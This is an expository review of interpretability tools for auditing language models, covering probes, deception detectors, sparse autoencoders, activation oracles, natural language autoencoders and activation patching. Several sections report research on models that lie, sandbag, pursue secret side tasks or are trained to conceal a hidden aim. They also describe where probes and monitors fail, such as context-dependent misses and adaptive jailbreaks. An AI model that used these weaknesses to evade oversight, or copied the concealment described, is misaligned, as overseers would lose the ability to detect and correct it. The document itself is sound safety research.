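Hewitt and Liang test for the first problem by giving the probe a task that it can only memorise. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can do well on this only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe and for a probe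 with one hidden layer, it was:

linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The larger probe was only 0.1 points better at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may just make words easier to identify.

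High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by memorising words, but selectivity is a rough measure and can rank probes wrongly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked highly selective on other tests but reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared. Activations carry information about which word is present, so control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task barely resembles language, since the best model for it is a pure memoriser.

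A control also has to test for the shortcut the auditor is worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. For a lie detector, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among conversations with the same prompt.

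### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any help from the activations. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, since a label that the probe thinks likely takes fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, and so on, the total is

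L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations represent the property simply, the probe learns it from few examples and L is small.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers had similar accuracy on real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the real tags had a much shorter code (96 kilobits, compared with 515). On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%, compared with 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative, but the real tags still had the shorter code (173 kilobits, compared with 302). Description length therefore helps to rule out a probe that succeeds because of its size or the amount of training data. It doesn't help to separate a property from others that correlate with it. If liars in the dataset always write formally, a direction for formality will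 give a short code too.

### Amnesic probing

None of these checks tests whether the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing properties from BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it found. If v is the unit vector in that direction, this replaces the representation h with h − (v·h)v. They repeated this with a new probe each time until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

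| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify where phrases start from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. The result also depended partly on the input. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing the information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions.

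The figures for grammatical relations are hard to interpret because removing 738 directions at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This more than restored word prediction for part of speech (97.3%) but did not fully restore it for grammatical relations (73.8%), so removing grammatical relations must have removed other information too.

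Amnesic probing can thus show that a probe's ability to read a property doesn't imply that the next step uses it. However, the procedure removes only what linear probes can find, and it may also remove a correlated property.

### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, return to the question of whether a probe computes a variable itself instead of reading it from the model, using text whose origin they know exactly. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each training text gave the first grid, the last grid and the actions, but never the grids in between. A probe then tried to read the intermediate grids from the model's activations. Even if the probe succeeded, it might have worked out those grids itself from the actions.

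To separate the two, Jin and Rinard train a second probe on the same model to predict the grids that would result if the actions had different meanings. Call the real rules M and the alternative M′, and let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe for rules B on a model trained on rules A. If acc(M, M) is higher than acc(M, M′), some of the probe's success comes from what the model learned, provided that

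acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

These conditions roughly mean that M′ is at least as easy to probe for as M. For instance, swapping the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right" should give rules exactly as difficult as the originals. Jin and Rinard report that the model had learned to represent the intermediate grids, including for new sequences of actions.

The method provides a proof, rather than a rule of thumb, that the probe's success does not come from the probe alone. But it does not show that the model uses the grids, and it requires knowing what the text would have been under different rules. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the idea of different rules may not make sense for a property like part of speech, and it is no easier to say what it would mean for lying.

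### Probes for deception

Researchers have put a lot of work into probes for deception, because a deceptive model's text may look honest. The best-known design comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers insert the same factual sentence as the model's reply after two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They save the activations for every token in the reply except the last five, so in a sentence about blue whales, the saved activations stop before the word "largest" or "smallest" appears. They then train a linear probe to predict which of the two prompts preceded the reply.

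The training data was very simple, but the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on tests. It also sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same prompts on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten datasets. Some came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and others from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive replies in six scenarios that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 for a game in which the model is explicitly told to lie, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance and 0.374 for lies told under pressure about known facts. However, probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that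 the original direction did not capture.

The choice of prompts explained 71% of the variation between 2,000 such probes, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. Picking the best prompts for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues picked them after seeing the test results, so this figure is an upper bound on what prompt selection would achieve in practice.

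A probe that separates lies from honest answers in one dataset can rank them in the wrong order in another. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using factual questions with instructions to lie or be honest. Its AUROC was 1.00 on new examples of that kind and 0.147 on a dataset of answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. A value so far below 0.5 suggests that the probe was tracking something that correlates with lying in the first dataset and with honesty in the second.

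Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive", the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probe separated these examples from honest ones just as well as it separated the successful lies, so it seems to have detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes for several kinds of truth transferred to one another and partly to honesty benchmarks, but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The probes transferred better in models that had not yet had chat training, which suggests that this training changes how models represent such lies.

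A probe may transfer poorly because the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice might just have a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model told to act as a dishonest trader might be playing a part. A prompt that seems to make a model lie might have changed what it believes, in which case its answer is honest. A high AUROC on such data would show that the probe matches the labels, but not necessarily that it detects deception.

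### Comparing probes with text monitors

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. In most of these, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the text is enough to determine the label. They used both linear probes and larger ones that combine information from several layers and many tokens.

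Their main test used AI agents doing computer tasks in the SHADE-Arena environments. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a secret side task. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the prewritten answers "No" and "Yes". Steps before the agent began the side task counted as negatives, so a probe that only detected the secret instruction would have raised false alarms on them.

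The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text-only monitor had 0.977. Probes had the higher AUROC on two of the three largest agents. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, across two sets of environments.

This result calls for caution. The text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, which might have given the side task away. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set every threshold using the test data, so the false-positive rate in real use could be higher than 1%. Even at 1% per step, an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm if errors were independent.

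Outperforming a text monitor does not show that a probe has found a variable the model uses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats such a gain as predictive value relative to the particular text monitor tested, not as evidence of a privileged or causal state.

A monitor that reads only the transcript cannot tell a lie from the truth when the same words are false from one model and true from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on this case, using eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on seven of the same models, so the later study's wider training data and new probe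 designs may have helped.

However, a simple behavioural measure did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. Token probabilities are outputs, so an auditor who can see them may not need the activations here. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly reports that in every model tested above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe did. A probe can still give a warning before the model has written anything.

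One of the hidden-goal models was trained to promote a fictional company, but only to users marked as enterprise customers. With those users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, for whom the model behaves normally, the probe caught 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, even a working probe may miss a hidden goal when an auditor tests the model in the wrong context.

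### Probes in production

Developers have begun to use probes to catch harmful requests from users. A probe used this way needs to predict which requests are harmful, but it matters little whether the model itself uses the variable the probe reads. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system of separate classifier models added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a mid-sized model needs well under a million arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The probes were about as robust to known jailbreaks as the fine-tuned classifiers when thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations.

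*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A basic linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, which works badly for long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 50 attack tokens that each add 10 to the total score raise the average by less than 0.001. Using only the highest-scoring tokens can cause false alarms, which one such probe raised on 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

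| | Basic linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
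| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. In Kramár and colleagues' table of results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro rank ahead of all the probes, although they write that one of their probes outperformed every language model. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large. The probes clearly achieve an error rate similar to the language models' at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

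Letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although most of the error bars overlap. Every method still missed some of the attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

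## Finding candidate variables without labels

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought of and labelled. An auditor who trains probes for lying and for test recognition will not learn from them about the model's guess at a user's nationality. Other methods start from the activations and interpret them afterwards. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many directions that then need descriptions. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly in words.

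### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the general form. In a common version, the encoder turns an activation h into

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ),

and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of h:

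ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f has one entry for each direction in the dictionary, usually many more than h has entries. The columns of W_d are the directions, which researchers call features, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

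The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of f for each input.

The superposition hypothesis motivates this method. If only a few of a network's overlapping concepts matter for any given word, a sum of a few directions might recover them separately. However, L rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so it doesn't measure what a direction means or whether later layers use it.

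### From a feature to a label

The features come without names. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024, had about 34 million, far too many for people to examine. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual solution. A second language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short label, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the label is scored by how closely the predictions match the actual activations.

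These passages must be different from the ones used to write the label. Suppose the twenty passages with the highest activations all mention coffee. The label "coffee" fits them, but so might "hot drinks" or "words that begin with 'coff'". Checking the label against the same twenty passages is circular, because the second model wrote it to fit them. New passages help only if they distinguish between the possible labels. A passage about coffins would help separate "coffee" from "words that begin with 'coff'", but ordinary text rarely mentions coffins. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore class a label supported only by selected activating examples as weak evidence.

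Even a label that passes such a test describes only the inputs that activate the feature. Two extensions of the method are meant to describe computation as well. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a component's output, such as what an MLP adds to the residual stream, from the component's input. Its features are therefore candidate steps in a computation. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to one output. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that these estimates help select candidate connections, but researchers still have to test the connections by intervening.

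### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

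Other labels were wrong. A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and one labelled as being about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on text about a photographer's exposure settings. Another, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. One labelled as being about climate change was active on 97% of tokens.

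Some of these features are quite predictable under a better label. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. This suggests that the feature tracks a string of letters and that the labelling model wrongly labelled it as a concept. An auditor could correct that label, but a feature for a string of letters is less useful than one for a concept.

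Labels were also poor at distinguishing between features. For each of five coffee features in layer 18, all labelled differently, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit the label. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but had different activations and different effects on the output. An auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" may therefore find several features and be unable to tell from their labels which one to monitor.

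Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand and used labels from one automated system, so their work does not show how common these errors are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if developers want to use features for safety.

### Features of the model or of the dictionary

A label can predict a feature's activation on new text without describing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model label them, then use each label to judge whether the feature was active on marked words in a passage.

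For the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped. The score can still detect a complete lack of structure, because it was near 0.5 in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A network with random weights preserves some of the structure of its input, including which word is present. It can therefore contain a feature that is active on a single word, and such a feature is easy to label.

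Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in the random models. They therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models. They recommend random models as a routine baseline for SAEs, similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes.

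Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find the natural units of a model's representations, a set that would be complete (no units are missing) and atomic (no unit can be split further). To test completeness, they added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and if it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, which is now counted twice. In GPT-2 Small, features from a 1,536-feature SAE tended to improve the reconstruction of a 768-feature SAE if their cosine similarity with every feature direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The smaller SAE had missed these features, and someone using it alone would have had no sign of what was missing.

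A larger dictionary is not always better, because the sparsity penalty favours features that combine several concepts. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the network's activation for a blue square is their sum. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them would have an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the network's activation perfectly, so training favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

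Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. For instance, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general, and recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task.

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

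Lamsiyah and colleagues explain in their survey that good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the true features, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Researchers can measure recovery directly only in synthetic data, where they know the true features because they created them. In one such experiment with 128 true features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 active per input but only 23.4% when it kept 50. A method that relies on assumptions about how often features occur recovered all of them when the assumptions were right and 3.9% when they were wrong. Recovery therefore depended on choosing the right settings, which nobody knows in advance for a real language model.

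The survey also discusses feature absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for false statements and another for medical myths. If the medical-myth feature also encodes that the myth is false, the false-statement feature may stay at zero when the model processes a medical myth. An auditor who monitored only the general feature would miss these cases, so an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

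### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the features that vary between runs matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones individually had little effect and were mostly active on rare surface forms, such as particular words. Different runs often found the same low-dimensional subspace but split it into different directions. In that case, the subspace would be a better candidate for an internal variable than any one direction.

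This is a good answer to the complaint that SAEs find arbitrary structure, but it does not show that the labels are correct. A feature for the letters "coff" could reappear in every run and still have the wrong label. A feature with a small average effect can also matter for safety, since an auditor may be looking for something that happens in one conversation in 10,000.

Another defence of SAEs is that they are useful for generating hypotheses, whether or not they find the model's true units. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the property is already known. They report that SAE features looked better than ordinary activations for classification in some studies, but the advantage shrank in comparisons with stronger probes. They see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable set of fine-grained features helps researchers discover something they had not thought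 to look for. If someone tests a wrong label, the only loss is the time the test takes. Missing features are a bigger problem for this use because they suggest no hypothesis to test.

### Activation oracles

An SAE can only describe an activation in terms of a fixed list of features. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a mixture of tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025). In one task, an initial instruction determines how the assistant in a conversation will behave. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about the assistant's behaviour, and is trained to give the answer the instruction implies. Other tasks are yes-or-no classification and predicting the text before or after the point where the activations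 came from.

Oracles therefore need labelled data, but the auditor can ask them about properties the data didn't cover. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could generalise well, and that adding more kinds of training data consistently helped. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, a game in which it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle reported the model's aim and the secret word, "tree".

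Researchers check oracles on questions whose answers they already know, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle could pass such tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and inferring the answer from that text. In the Taboo example, an oracle that reconstructed the model's hints might guess "tree" from them, just as the user is supposed to. This correct answer would not show that the activation represented the secret word.

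An auditor's question can also lead an oracle to make up an answer. If the auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer plausibly without using the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by about 10%. When they asked about a reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an unrelated reason involving memorable brand names. They used a minimal training recipe, with question-and-answer data from a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

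### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, developed a method that does not require questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one of the word vectors in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

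‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a description from which another model can rebuild the activation must contain much of the activation's information.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser is trained to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added this stage because, when they began with plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, as it had never received a middle-layer activation as an input. In the second stage, the reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. A penalty limits how far the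 verbaliser drifts from its starting point.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a truthful description, because the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, some early runs without the first stage of training degenerated into garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up.

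The descriptions also conveyed known facts about the input better as training went on, although sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. The tests are useful for comparing NLAs, but they do not show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

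NLAs invent details at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the passage did not mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test single claims.

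Researchers can check all of these claims against the text. The claims most important to an auditor are about the model, such as that it suspects a test, and nobody can look those up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' accuracy results do not cover them. One reason for caution is that the training summaries were Claude's guesses about what a model would be "thinking", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that these introduce unknown biases.

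Researchers can test a claim about the model by editing the claim, making the corresponding change to the model's activations, and checking whether its behaviour changes. In a toy experiment, a system prompt indicated that the model would receive a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and adding a random vector had a smaller effect. This suggests that the description captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through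 Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. The second stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so applying it to every token of a long transcript is impractical. Anthropic still used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

### The auditing benchmark

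Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help with a complete audit, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included made-up documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The biases included a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes and a harmful aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

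The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its combination of tools varied between runs and could include conversation with the model, an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data. It succeeded only if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, which required more than noticing the chocolate.

| Access to training data | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
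|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Documents from the first stage of training only | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. The SAE had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them, which shows how a dictionary can miss the one concept an auditor needs. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of separate biases the agents found.

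The comparison gave the NLA some advantages. Its two language models started as copies of the model under audit, so they had already learned from the Oxford documents. The verbaliser may have drawn on what it had already learned as well as on what was in the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden aim, but it does matter to someone who claims that the activation contains an internal variable for that aim.

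Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used earlier research to choose a layer. They trained their NLA just before the middle of the network, where that research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about reward models, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Finally, the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept the rules fixed for all runs.

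## Changing the variable: patching, ablation and steering

Probes, SAE features and written descriptions of activations can all suggest variables that a model might use, but testing whether it does use one requires changing that variable during a run. Patching does this by copying an activation from one run into another, ablation by removing the contribution of a component or direction, and steering by pushing the activations along a chosen direction.

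### A patching experiment, step by step

The standard example is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect-object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They worked backwards from the output by hand, patching and ablating components.

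Suppose we want to know whether one attention head carries the information about which name comes next. The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence above, and we save its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered sentence again, but we replace the head's output at the last token with its output from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

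To measure the effect, we use the scores (logits) that the model gives the two names before softmax. The logit difference is

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Suppose LD is 3.2 in the clean run, −2.8 in the altered run and −1.3 in the patched run. (These numbers are invented.) Softmax exponentiates the scores, so "Mary" is e^3.2, or about 25, times as likely as "John" in the clean run. The normalised effect of the patch is

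(LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_clean − LD_altered) = (−1.3 + 2.8) / (3.2 + 2.8) = 0.25.

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. This head moves the model a quarter of the way from "John" to "Mary". A real experiment would average the effect over many pairs of sentences.

Another measure is how often the patch changes which name is more likely. The head in our example would score zero on this pair, because "John" is still ahead after the patch. He and colleagues used this measure on GPT-2 Small, with 2,048 pairs of prompts and the 14 most influential heads. Patching the best single head changed the answer in 7.2% of pairs, the best two together in 46.6%, the best three in 90.5% and the best four in 98.2%. Testing heads one at a time would therefore have badly understated their combined effect.

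The result also depends on how we alter the sentence. Our two sentences differ only in the repeated name, so patching can reveal only components whose output depends on that name. A head that responds to one person giving something to another would have much the same output in both runs, so patching it would have almost no effect. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that swapping the names and changing the sentence template can make different heads appear necessary.

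### Necessity and sufficiency

The patch above tests sufficiency, meaning whether restoring the clean value of one component brings back the clean answer when everything else comes from the altered run. Patching from the altered run into the clean one tests necessity. The results can differ when two heads each supply the right name. If either head is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, whereas a model that needs both makes each one necessary but not sufficient.

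Researchers can also test whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour by ablating it. They might replace it with zero (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or its value on a randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation). Suppose a head's output along some direction is 8 when the answer is "Mary" and 12 when it is "John", and both answers are equally common. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to 10, and resample ablation sets it to 8 or 12.

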